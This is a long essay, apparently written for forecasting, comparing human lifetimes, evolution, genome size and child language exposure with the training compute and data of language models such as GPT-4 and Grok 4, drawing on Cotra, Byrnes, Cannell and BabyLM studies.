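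His own guess is that the factor should be far below 1 once engineers have had a few years to write efficient versions of the algorithm. For instance, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a circuit of about 30 neurons that maintains a steady rhythm.

I think Byrnes is right about the analogy with artifacts, because the energy it takes to manufacture something has no clear bearing on how many FLOP a learner needs. But the double-counting objection doesn't justify removing the whole penalty. Developers who have only a worse learning algorithm than the brain's will need more FLOP than a brain even on perfect chips, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't include that extra computation. Cotra asked how many FLOP the algorithms of 2020 would need, while Byrnes asked how many the brain's own algorithm would need, so the factor could be 1,000 for her question and less than 1 for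 his.

### Real training runs

Developers have since spent far more than 1e24 FLOP on single models. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. The table compares some well-known runs with a lifetime of learning. The GPT-3 figure is worked out above, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

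| Model | Training FLOP | Divided by 1e24 (a lifetime) | Divided by 1e27 (with the penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 21 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 64 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | 150 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 460 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 500 | 0.5 |

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Epoch AI calculated GPT-4's total from the hardware and the length of the run. It labels its Claude Opus 4 figure speculative, with a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26. When companies disclose too little, it sometimes infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known totals. The Grok 4 estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, and Epoch AI describes those statements as often vague. If the Grok 4 estimate were off by a factor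 of two, the true figure could be 1e27, but it would still be far above 1e24.

No one seems to have published an estimate of the training compute for any of the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but not how much went into any one model. Epoch AI (2026) also reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute used in the largest training run had grown at that rate after Grok 4, it would have passed 1e27 FLOP within about five months and reached roughly 5e27 by the end of 2026.

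That extrapolation could easily be wrong, because a newer model doesn't always take more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. The totals in the table cover only the training of the finished model. They leave out failed experiments and trial runs, just as the lifetime anchor leaves out the evolution that produced the child.

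### What it means to have passed a lifetime

By Cotra's arithmetic, training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as a human upbringing, yet Grok 4 came nowhere near raising economic growth tenfold. If the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, then training compute can't have been the only thing missing in 2025.

The simplest explanation is that the learning algorithms were worse than the brain's. Comparisons between AI models also suggest that algorithms matter a lot. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements the other companies had made. By Epoch AI's figures, Claude Opus 4 took about 30% as much compute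 as Grok 4.

We can't tell from this whether the missing algorithm is a single discovery, as Byrnes supposes, or a long series of small improvements to neural networks. The second fits better with how much neural networks have improved without such a discovery.

Grok 4 does not refute the lifetime anchor with Cotra's penalty either. Her median was 1e27 FLOP, meaning she thought there was an even chance that a transformative model would need more, so it is unsurprising that a run of 5e26 fell short. The run is somewhat stronger evidence against the anchor than its raw compute suggests, because her median was for 2020 algorithms and xAI had better ones. Adjusted for those improvements, Grok 4's effective compute may well have exceeded 1e27 FLOP. Several runs of 1e28 FLOP or more without a transformative model would be much harder to reconcile with the anchor.

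A training run also gives a model a different mix of abilities from the one a person gets from growing up. GPT-3 was trained on 100 times as much text as anyone could read in a lifetime, and its developers used compute to give it a breadth of knowledge that no single worker has or needs. But its training included no handling of objects or months-long projects with colleagues. Grok 4's training took 500 times the computation of a human upbringing, but some of that probably went toward abilities beyond any one person's, so the ratio is a poor measure of how inefficiently the model learned.

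### Repeating the sum with other brain estimates

The other possible explanation for why 1e24 FLOP wasn't enough is that the brain performs more than 1e15 FLOP/s. Each row below multiplies a different estimate of the brain's speed by a billion seconds. The costs again assume 2.5e18 FLOP per dollar.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in a lifetime | With a penalty of 1,000 | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training | Cost of one lifetime |
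|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (Byrnes) | 1e23 | 1e26 | 5,000 | $40,000 |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 1e24 | 1e27 | 500 | $400,000 |
| 1e17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 1e26 | 1e29 | 5 | $40 million |
| 1e20 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | 1e29 | 1e32 | 0.005 | $40 billion |
| 1e21 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | 1e30 | 1e33 | 0.0005 | $400 billion |

If the brain performs 1e17 FLOP/s, training GPT-4 used about a fifth of the computation in a human lifetime, and training Grok 4 used five lifetimes' worth. Their algorithms therefore need not be far worse than the brain's.

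At 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, and even Grok 4's training used only a two-thousandth to a two-hundredth of that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could therefore say that nobody has yet come close to testing whether a lifetime's computation is enough. But their figures make it hard to explain why existing models work so well. GPT-3's training would equal 5 to 50 minutes of one brain's activity, and GPT-4's would equal six hours to two and a half days, yet these models can do things that a baby of that age can't, such as hold a conversation and write a working program.

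A fairer comparison might count only the brain's language areas. If they perform a tenth of the brain's computation, in line with Byrnes's guess about their size, GPT-4's training equals two to 24 days of their activity. GPT-4 learned from text that people had already written, so its data was far richer in useful knowledge than a newborn's. Even so, anyone who accepts the high brain estimate has to conclude that neural networks acquire some human skills with thousands of times less computation than a brain would use. The brain's lifetime total would then be a poor guide to how much computation AI needs, which undermines premise 2 of the timelines argument.

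### Cannell's model of capability and training compute

In 2022 Cannell proposed a simpler relationship, with no penalty and no horizon lengths. In his model, the capability of a well-designed learner depends on its total training compute:

$$P = C \times T$$

$C$ is the computation per step and $T$ is the number of steps. The same formula applies to animals and machines, with an animal's training lasting from birth to maturity. He used his own judgement to rank a selection of both by ability, then compared the ranking with their total computation. The total is about 1e11 operations for a roundworm, 1e17 for a honey bee, 2e21 for a cat and 2e22 for a raven. For CLIP, OpenAI's image model, it is about 1e21, the same as for the visual cortex of an owl monkey. He rated CLIP's vision between the monkey's and a person's.

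He puts the human brain at 1e25 FLOP, ten times Cotra's figure before the penalty. He counts about 1e14 synaptic events a second, but treats them as equivalent to perhaps 1e16 FLOP/s in a neural network, because a network performs many operations on connections that a brain would leave idle. GPT-3's training compute, 3e23 FLOP, is a little below his estimate of 1e24 for the brain's language areas. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, based on the growth in training compute.

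Cannell agrees that AGI may need new algorithms, but he thinks hardware is the real constraint, since researchers have plenty of ideas and need a lot of compute to test them. On that view, cheap computing lets researchers find the algorithms, so training compute can predict AI progress even though it isn't sufficient by itself. Byrnes takes nearly the opposite position, that the hardware may exist for years before someone has the right idea.

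GPT-4's training compute exceeded 1e25 FLOP by a factor of two, and Grok 4's by a factor of 50. Neither refutes the model, because Cannell allows about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in the brain's total. Cannell also says only that projects using several orders of magnitude more than the brain are unlikely to be short of compute.

Whales fit the formula less well. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has about 3.7e10 neurons in its cortex, compared with 1.5e10 in a person's. It matures sooner, but not by enough to cancel the difference, so the formula should rate it at least as high as a person if the two species have similar numbers of synapses per neuron. Cannell attributes whales' lack of technology to their poorer surroundings and to the absence of a language like ours, which lets each person learn from earlier generations. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes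 capability depend on data quality as well as training compute.

His model captures a broad pattern across 14 orders of magnitude, from roundworms to people. But the rankings behind it are too rough to show whether a machine needs 1e25 or 1e27 FLOP to match a person, and the largest known training runs fall between those two.

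## Deciding how much of evolution's work must be repeated

The lifetime anchor includes only computation after birth, but natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If that history gave children abilities that a machine also needs, the anchor's 1e24 FLOP leaves out part of the training. The missing part could be almost nothing or more than 1e41 FLOP, depending on whether developers can avoid repeating evolution's search.

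### Adding up every nervous system in history

For her evolution anchor, Cotra supposes that training a transformative model takes as much computation as all the animals in our evolutionary history performed. The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny, so she treats the typical one as a nematode that performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumes that 1e21 of them were alive at any time:

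$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This equals the computation in 1e17 human lifetimes. At the previous section's price of 2.5e18 FLOP per dollar, it would cost $4e22, hundreds of millions of times what the world economy produces in a year.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier estimated the number of neurons in all animals. They assumed 1e19 insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating them all would take 1e28 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's figure. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neurons were, though their inputs seem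 to give at least 1e34. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't be enough.

As a separate check, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how many FLOP evolution could have performed with the energy Earth received over a billion years, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. If animals computed as efficiently as a human brain, the upper bound is 6e40 FLOP. Counting the energy used by the whole human body lowers it to 2e40. The corresponding best guesses are 9e37 and 2e37, and the lower bounds are about 2e36 and 2e35.

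These upper bounds are less secure than they look. Earth's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year. At the brain's rate of 5e13 FLOP per joule, a billion years of that energy would power 2e47 FLOP, so a bound of 6e40 FLOP assumes that less than a millionth of it went into computing. That is plausible, since most sunlight never reaches a living thing, but a larger share would raise the bound. Ege Erdil started from the Landauer limit, made his own deductions for waste, and arrived at 1e45 FLOP.

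### Waste, scenery and luck

Evolution's total would be a good guide to training compute only if developers had to search as inefficiently as natural selection did. Shulman and Bostrom list many inefficiencies that developers could avoid. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems that kept up with parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring. In dangerous places, most animals died before better learning could help them, and a bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity. Cotra adds that ecology determined how many animals there were, so populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

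Nobody knows how much computing an engineer could save by avoiding all this. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which would reduce Cotra's total to 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. This range is too wide to constrain a forecast much, since its low end is a thousandth of the computing used to train the image classifier ResNet-152.

A rerun might also cost more than 1e41 FLOP, because Cotra counts only the animals' brains. Real animals had a world to live in for free, but simulated ones would need a simulated world. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of the extra cost:

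- Running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5e27 FLOP.
- Running a 2000s-era simulation of the atmosphere for that long would take about 4e29 FLOP.
- One blogger's simulation of every relevant atom would take 1e60 FLOP, assuming one FLOP per atom per second.

The first two amounts of computation are negligible beside 1e41, but a single *Minecraft* world couldn't hold 1e21 worms. If developers used as much computing power for the world as for the brains, they would have about 2e10 FLOP/s for each square metre of Earth's surface. That is only 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm's body and immediate surroundings, though it seems ample for scenery. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly and need much less computation.

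The role of luck in the evolution of intelligence is harder to estimate. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, any intelligent observers would find that it had evolved on theirs. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Because of it, our existence can't show that a single rerun of Earth's history would probably produce intelligence, and developers might have to simulate a vast number of planets.

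Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules for reasoning about such cases. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist. It strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, but many people find it hard to accept because it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. If the group is all intelligent species, every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so you can't infer from evolution's success on Earth how likely it was.

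Under the self-sampling assumption, other facts about evolution can still provide evidence. Octopuses and crows became clever, although people could have existed even if they hadn't. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and complex learning, memory and tool use developed separately in both lines. Evolving those abilities from a simple nervous system was therefore probably not a fluke. But this evidence can't rule out luck in the evolution of traits the two lines already shared, such as neurons, and octopus intelligence may not be a kind that could develop into ours.

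The timing of evolution also limits how much luck was involved. Robin Hanson compares evolution to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour. Among people who succeed, the time left after the last lock tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard one, so many hard locks would leave very little time. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which suggests that only a few steps in our evolution were very improbable. By Hanson's calculation, with seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

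Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not refute it. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's calculation that correcting for these effects could add up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's anchor to 1e47 FLOP. Erdil also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years.

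Cotra gave a 10% chance that, with 2020 algorithms, even her evolution anchor would be too low. Her main reason for not giving a higher chance was how well AI had done with so little compute. At 1e25 FLOP a second, evolution would have used as much compute as AlphaStar's training in a hundredth of a second, and as much as Grok 4's in about 50 seconds. If AI developers had to search as evolution did, neither system should be more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Grok 4 had the advantage of learning from human writing, but developers who can use that writing don't need to repeat the evolution of the people who wrote it.

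### What fits in a genome

Evolved information about how to build a brain is passed on mostly through DNA. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, and only some of that concerns the brain. Storing one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, about 130,000 times as much as the whole genome holds. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make a similar comparison for the cortex alone and find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. A nematode's genome, by contrast, has ample room to list every connection among its 302 neurons.

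Genes therefore can't specify a person's synapses one by one. They can encode rules for growth, such as which types of cell should connect, while development and experience determine the details. An adult's vocabulary and professional knowledge have to be learned.

We can infer little from the limit on size about how hard the rules were to find. A ten-digit code is short, but someone guessing at random may need billions of attempts. Similarly, a 750-megabyte genome could contain the result of an enormous search.

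Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that these compact rules produce many of the abilities usually credited to learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, before they could have learned from many examples. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

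Zador accepts that some of what animals know is learned. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, using brain cells that each respond to a particular place. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but each map's content is learned. Human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose faces they are. He thinks this kind of starting structure lets animals learn quickly, and that AI might need something similar.

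Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small genome could encode a useful skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the first one's weights. The generated network identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% by chance and 98% after ordinary training. On a harder set of colour photographs, a generator 92 times smaller than the network it generated produced one that was 76% accurate before its own training, against 89% after ordinary training.

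So a short set of rules can produce a network that works at "birth". But the networks then learned no faster than ordinary ones, although they started further ahead. The digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights, while a compressed version of the photograph network's early layers did help with recognising house numbers. The experiment therefore supports Zador's claim about innate skills more than his claim about fast learning. The researchers also compressed their networks hundreds of times less than the genome compresses the brain's wiring, and they had to train a network on the task before they could compress it.

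Byrnes draws a different lesson from the genome's size. He thinks the genome mainly encodes a learning algorithm, together with drives such as hunger and curiosity that give the learner something to aim for. Engineers could write both directly. He compares the genome to the settings that developers choose before training a neural network, and an adult's synapses to the parameters that training produces. One human life then corresponds to one training run, and evolution to trying different settings. Developers wouldn't need millions of generations to find good settings, because they can run small experiments, work out what went wrong and extrapolate to larger models. Byrnes guessed that 10 to 100 full-length runs would be enough, though he said the number wasn't based on anything in particular.

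Both views allow for innate structure, but they differ over how intricate it is and whether a machine needs it. Zador's best examples are skills such as walking and burrowing, which matter for a robot but much less for an AI that writes software. He also calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning. He suspects that once AI reaches the level of a mouse, human intelligence may be only a small step further, since our brains seem to use no fundamentally new principles. Most of the work would then lie in rediscovering the foundations shared by all mammals. Byrnes is encouraged that the code that defines and trains a language model takes up far less than 750 megabytes. Developers have already written one learning algorithm that works well in that space, although it isn't the brain's.

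### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor falls between a human lifetime and the whole of evolution in the computation it requires. She assumes that developers search for something like a genome, using neural network training methods instead of natural selection. The model has only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, but runs at 1e16 FLOP/s. Feedback comes after one to 32 years of subjective time, because a genome can be evaluated only over a life. Her median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP, enough to simulate nearly two billion childhoods of five or six years each.

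That is about 1/30,000 of her estimate for an ordinary neural network trained with feedback after similarly long periods. Nearly all the reduction comes from having 1/400,000 as many parameters, and Cotra doubted that developers could achieve it soon. Ordinary networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, whereas this one would perform millions. Nobody knew how to design such a network, or whether standard training methods could find good settings for it.

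She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games would have cost about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts. AI models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks, but the leading ones have far more than 7.5e8 parameters, so their success doesn't support the genome anchor.

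Byrnes objects to the analogy between trained parameters and genes, because he thinks the parameters correspond to synapses. If they corresponded to genes, all the learning a person does after birth would have to happen while the finished model runs. Cotra found another interpretation more plausible, in which the genome's size only indicates how many of an ordinary network's training examples need to be years long.

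### What a forecaster can assume

| Assumption about evolution's work | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Already paid for: developers have a learner as good as a newborn | 1e24, or 1e27 with Cotra's penalty |
| Replaced by design and experiment, at 10 to 100 lifetimes | 1e25–1e26 |
| Rerun as a search over genome-sized models | 3e33 |
| Rerun in full | 2e35–1e41, or up to 1e47 if Earth was lucky |

The first two rows assume that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra's penalty already includes an allowance for the trial and error needed to build in what babies are born with, so multiplying it by Byrnes's 10 to 100 runs would count some of that work twice.

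The most reasonable of the four assumptions is that design and experiment can replace evolution's search, because that is how developers have made progress so far. The total in the table may be too low, since each attempt could need far more than 1e24 FLOP. A hundred attempts the size of Grok 4's training run would take 5e28 FLOP, which is still less than a trillionth of Cotra's evolution anchor. Assuming that none of evolution's work must be repeated makes sense only if you think current learning algorithms are good enough, or that neuroscientists will soon be able to copy the brain's. The estimate for a full rerun is useful mainly as a rough upper limit, and it depends on how lucky evolution was on Earth and how detailed a simulated world would have to be.

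## Comparing how much data people and machines need

Whatever evolution contributes, a child still has to hear a language to learn it. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate that children hear 1e7 to 1e8 words in early development, while developers often train large language models on 1e12 to 1e13. The gap is four to six orders of magnitude. Someone who heard a million words a month would need over 800,000 years to hear 1e13. Including the school years narrows the gap only modestly, since Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Once Upon a Time* that a child has met 1e8 to 1e9 words by the age of 13.

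As with training compute, machines need more data partly because they learn a breadth of knowledge that no child has. The rest of the gap reflects a difference in how much people and machines learn from each word.

### Counting bytes instead of words

Children also see, hear and touch things, and a count of words ignores nearly all of that. Suppose that each of the million or so nerve fibres from each eye carries one byte a second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four:

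$$2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \times 5.8\times10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At six bytes per word, including the space, 1e13 words of text come to 6e13 bytes. Measured in bytes, the four-year-old has received twice as much data as the model, instead of about 1/200,000 as much. The AI researcher Yann LeCun often makes this comparison, with varying assumptions about how much each fibre carries.

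Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, thinks the raw count of bytes is meaningless because most of what we see is so predictable. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives millions of bytes a second and learns very little from them. He notes that image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child took in one entirely new picture a second at 300 tokens each, the total by age four would be about 2e10 tokens, or 1/500 of what a large model is trained on. Real scenes change much less than that from one second to the next, so the actual total would be lower.

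Blind children provide a more direct test, since they receive none of those visual bytes. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described blind children who were sometimes slow to begin talking but then learned language much as sighted children do. The children also learned to use words such as "look" sensibly. So a child doesn't need 1e14 bytes of vision to learn to talk. But a blind child still has touch, sound, movement and other people, so this evidence can't rule out that experience of the world makes each word more informative. Vision may also matter much more for physical skills than for language.

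### Training models on a child's number of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 10 million words with the first two to five years of a child's life and 100 million with roughly the first 12.

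The usual test is a benchmark called BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other differs from it by a single error, as in "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best results:

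| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, a BabyLM winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2, an older and plainer design | 100 million | 75% |
| Individual adults | | close to 90% |

Adults are a fair standard because several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words. On common grammar, the best small models score within a few points of people. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised the score by only five points, so a model learns much of its grammar from the first 10 million.

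Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The girl who is asleep is tall" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first "is" would say "Is the girl who asleep is tall?" Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models barely beat chance on tests of question formation, whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million. On a wider set of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

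BabyLM models also have some advantages over children. They usually train on the same text several times, and the rules did not impose a ten-pass limit until 2025. Ten passes over 100 million words come to a billion words. The text also often differs from what children hear. Bazin and colleagues estimate that speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text.

Training models on text closer to what children hear doesn't reliably help. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as they did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and children learn in different ways.

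Feng, Tan and Frank trained models on the speech around individual children. Twenty English-speaking families had recorded their daily lives with cameras worn by children between six months and three years old. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. The researchers tested grammar with pairs of sentences that used only simple words, again with 50% as chance. GPT-2 models trained on one family's speech averaged 55%, and the one trained on the largest family's data scored 58%. Training on the speech of all 20 families, 2.8 million tokens in total, raised the score to 67%. Even with all this data, the models scored about 50% on tests of everyday knowledge, such as whether an event is plausible.

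These children heard far more than the cameras recorded. Children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, so even the largest family's transcript covers at most a few months of listening. The low scores therefore don't show that a model would fail if trained on everything a toddler hears.

In a follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models on samples of 100,000 words from 16 children, then tested each model on speech from every child's home. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's own home better than speech from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave each word about 1.7 times the probability. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the model's own training sample, such as names and household terms, although these made up only 6% of the test. A simple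 program that counts sequences of up to five words produced almost the same pattern. With so little text, the networks had mostly learned which words occur together in a particular home.

These experiments suggest that much of the data gap lies outside basic grammar. A model can learn common grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but it can't learn how the world works from them. A five-year-old already knows a great deal about pets, cups and other people, while large models have to get such knowledge mostly from text, which takes many more words.

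### Faster learning with age

Children don't learn from words at a constant rate. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) analysed repeated vocabulary checklists that parents filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

Frank's model treats each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, a drop falls into the bucket, and the child learns the word when it is full. He asked whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older. In a simplified form, the odds that a child of age $t$ says a given word are proportional to

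$$t^{\kappa}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, each hour of listening adds the same amount of evidence at every age. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If $\kappa$ is 11, the odds that a child says a particular word nearly triple between 20 and 22 months, whereas a $\kappa$ of 1 would raise them by only 10%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

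He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their values of $\kappa$ clustered around 1. To check that repeated passes over the same text hadn't hidden an acceleration, he also trained separate models on samples of increasing size, starting at 500,000 words, and again found none. Multiplying the data by a given factor removed the same fraction of the remaining error each time.

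Part of the acceleration probably comes from growing up, since memory, attention and the control of speech all improve during these years. The checklists record which words a child says, so a child who understands a word but can't yet pronounce it counts as not knowing it. Frank also suggests that children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out what a new word means. Gwern thinks adults can learn a language about as efficiently as children if they spend enough time on it.

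Frank's result implies that a single number for a child's sample efficiency over the whole of childhood averages slow early learning with much faster later learning. The early period most resembles training a network from random weights.

### Working through the Chinchilla scaling law

The models' steady returns follow a pattern that researchers also find at much larger scales. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which people call the Chinchilla scaling law after a model in the same paper:

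$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the original Chinchilla paper. They found that the published constants for its scaling law fitted the data poorly, and calculated new ones.

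| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$, $a$ | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| $B$, $b$ | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
| Data term at 1e8 tokens | 2.36 | 2.47 |
| Data term at 1e13 tokens | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Lowest possible loss at 1e8 tokens | 4.05 | 4.29 |
| Lowest possible loss at 1e13 tokens | 1.78 | 1.85 |

The bottom two rows assume an infinitely large model, for which the size term vanishes. On this fit, the loss cannot fall below 4.05 or 4.29 with 1e8 tokens, about a child's amount of data, however large the model is. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model would give the right next token a typical probability of about 1.4% if trained on 1e8 tokens, compared with 16% if trained on 1e13. A model of about 4 million parameters trained on 1e13 tokens would do as well as an infinitely large one trained on 1e8.

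Correcting the constants hardly affects this conclusion, but halving the data term then takes about seven times as much text instead of about 12 times.

But the calculation applies the formula far outside the range of data it was based on. Hoffmann and colleagues used between about 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, so 100 million tokens is a fiftieth of their smallest amount. Feng and Frank warn that new vocabulary and the details of training may matter more when data are this scarce. The formula also describes models that read their text about once, so it doesn't cover repeated study of the same text.

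The formula's main limitation is that it describes only one way of learning. A child who has heard 1e8 words doesn't have a loss of 4.29 in any useful sense. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at using language. The formula is good evidence that developers can't match a child by making ordinary models larger, but we can't use it to estimate how much text a different kind of learner would need.

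### Explanations for the gap

If richer input explained the gap, adding pictures or actions to a model's training should make it learn from text much faster, but Gwern finds no sign of this. Models trained on both pictures and text improve with more data at about the same rate as text-only models. Training on robot data had not improved performance at other tasks, though robots had benefited from models trained on text. Ordering the text from simple to complex, as a parent might, hasn't brought consistent gains in BabyLM either. These results count against any simple version of the explanation, but a child may still benefit from hearing "cup" at the moment someone hands over a cup, an experience that captioned pictures reproduce poorly.

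Children also choose what to explore, ask questions and get answers. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can learn from far fewer. Gwern doubts this explains much, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and press buttons more or less at random.

Mayer Martins and colleagues tested a kind of social learning. They trained a small GPT-2 model on BabyLM text and had it write stories, which a larger model from Meta rated for readability, coherence and creativity. They used the ratings to adjust the small model's parameters. After feedback on 331,200 stories, a model trained on 90 million words scored better than one trained on 500 million words without feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as 1 million words of input, and it made up for training on 410 million fewer words of text.

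That 410-fold saving applies to storytelling as the larger model judged it. Scores on most of the BabyLM tests hardly changed, although the model that had read the most improved from 30% to 33% at keeping track of people and objects. Feedback did little for a model that had read only 20 million words, whose stories earned marks close to zero before and after. The count of 1 million words also leaves out the stories that the model wrote and learned from, and all the text used to train its teacher. Human teachers have a long education too, so this last advantage isn't unfair, but someone had to train the teacher first.

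Other attempts at learning through conversation did worse. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), models trained on dialogue and then given several kinds of feedback scored at most 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for an ordinary baseline. They too were better at keeping track of things, scoring 36% against 28%. Interaction seems to teach a model to follow a situation more than it teaches grammar. This gain is much too narrow to explain a gap of four to six orders of magnitude.

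Noam Chomsky gave an older explanation. He argued that the sentences children hear are consistent with endless possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Some researchers think that language models have refuted him, because they learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models do so only with far more text than a child hears. With a child's amount, they fail on constructions that Chomsky's followers cite, such as questions. This doesn't prove that children have an innate grammar, since the models might lack something more general. For example, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* reports that a human-like limit on memory helped models learn from BabyLM text, and that limit isn't specific to grammar.

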